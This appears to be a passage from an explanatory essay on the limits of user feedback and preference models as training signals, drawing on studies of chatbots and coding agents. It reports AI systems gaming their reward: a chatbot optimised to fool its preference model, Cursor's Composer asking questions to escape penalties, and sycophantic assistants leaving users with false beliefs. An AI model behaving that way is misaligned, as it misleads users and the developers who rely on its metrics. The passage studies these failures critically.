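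A preference model can fail to predict what people will do. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot built on Meta's Llama 3.1. On prompts from users, the preference model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time, an unusually high figure. Yet people who used version 12 engaged with it 2.9 per cent less. The developers concluded that they had trained the chatbot to produce responses that the preference model could not judge reliably, and they now treat a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

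### Accepted and rejected code

Programming leaves a better record than conversation, because the record can show whether a developer later deleted a suggestion they had accepted. Many coding assistants now edit files themselves instead of only giving advice, but the developer still decides what to commit to the project.

GitHub originally tuned its assistant Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. It explains in *The road to better completions* that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) found that acceptance rate was the best single predictor of how productive developers felt, but still a weak one, with a correlation of 0.24, or about 6 per cent of the variation.

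According to *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), developers and projects that had accepted more suggestions in the past were more likely to accept the next one. Habit may explain part of the acceptance rate, or the assistant may suit their work better.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) followed code from conversation to commit in almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions that developers had agreed to share. Of the code the agents wrote, 59 per cent ended up in a commit, and developers deleted most of the rest. Developers interrupted the agent or pushed back in about half of their prompts, while the agent asked for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns. The agents therefore learned much of what their users wanted by being corrected after they had acted.

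In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, users kept 65 per cent of the code, compared with 56 per cent when human and agent both contributed. But an automatic scanner found about three times as many new security flaws per line in the commits written almost entirely by the agent. Baumann and colleagues point out that users may have kept more code because it was better or because they checked it less. The security results support the second explanation, although the tasks may also have differed.

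Later changes to the code are the closest thing in these records to a measure of reversal. *Will It Survive?* (2026) compared merged code from AI agents with human code in the same projects. Developers changed code from Copilot and OpenAI's Codex no sooner than human code, but they changed code from Devin, another agent, somewhat more often within two weeks. The comparison covers only code that had passed review. A follow-up by the same team, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), argues that the result depends on how survival is measured. Code can also survive because nobody has looked at it again.

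Rejections can be more informative than acceptances. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) studied agents' comments on code and found that the most common reason for rejecting one was that the developer had written the code that way on purpose. Core developers gave most of these replies. An agent that reads them learns about an aim it didn't know, which it couldn't learn from a rejection without a reason.

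Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its agent Composer on such responses while people use it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that in A/B tests the agent's edits persisted 2.3 per cent more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1 per cent. But at one point Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Meta's chatbot had learned to ask too few questions. In both cases the number of questions depended on the reward and was a poor measure of how much the system needed to know.

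Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. At that pace, Calvano and colleagues' results imply that users would have to learn an adviser's habits faster than most could.

### What the records can't show, and where experiments disagree

None of the conversation logs shows what a user would have done without advice. A person who sends a message drafted by Claude might have written a worse one on her own. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor randomly assigned users to different versions of an assistant, so their tests can compare those versions with each other but not with having no assistant.

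The labels are another weak point. Claude rated conversations with Claude. Its ratings were within one step of a human's in over 95 per cent of cases, but the scale has only four steps, so "mild" and "moderate" count as agreement. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations that had moderate or severe signs. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts so that others can repeat the analysis, but only the companies have access to the conversations. OpenAI's explanation of its failure is similarly hard for outsiders to check.

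In the records, many Claude users approved of conversations that had left them with false beliefs. This supports the experimental finding that people's opinion of an adviser is a poor measure of how much it influences them.

The evidence conflicts on whether people like sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred the less sycophantic chatbot, whereas ChatGPT's users reportedly returned more often to the sycophantic one. A bias in which users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can't explain this, because people can return without rating anything. The experiment mostly concerned impersonal choices, while many people consult ChatGPT about their own lives, where agreement may be more welcome. The two chatbots may also have flattered people in different ways.

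The trends over time also appear to conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann saw no rise in sycophancy among newer models, but signs of disempowerment became more common in the rated Claude conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't isolate the cause of this increase, because the people, their problems and their willingness to confide in an AI could all have changed along with the model, which isn't the case in a test with standard messages.
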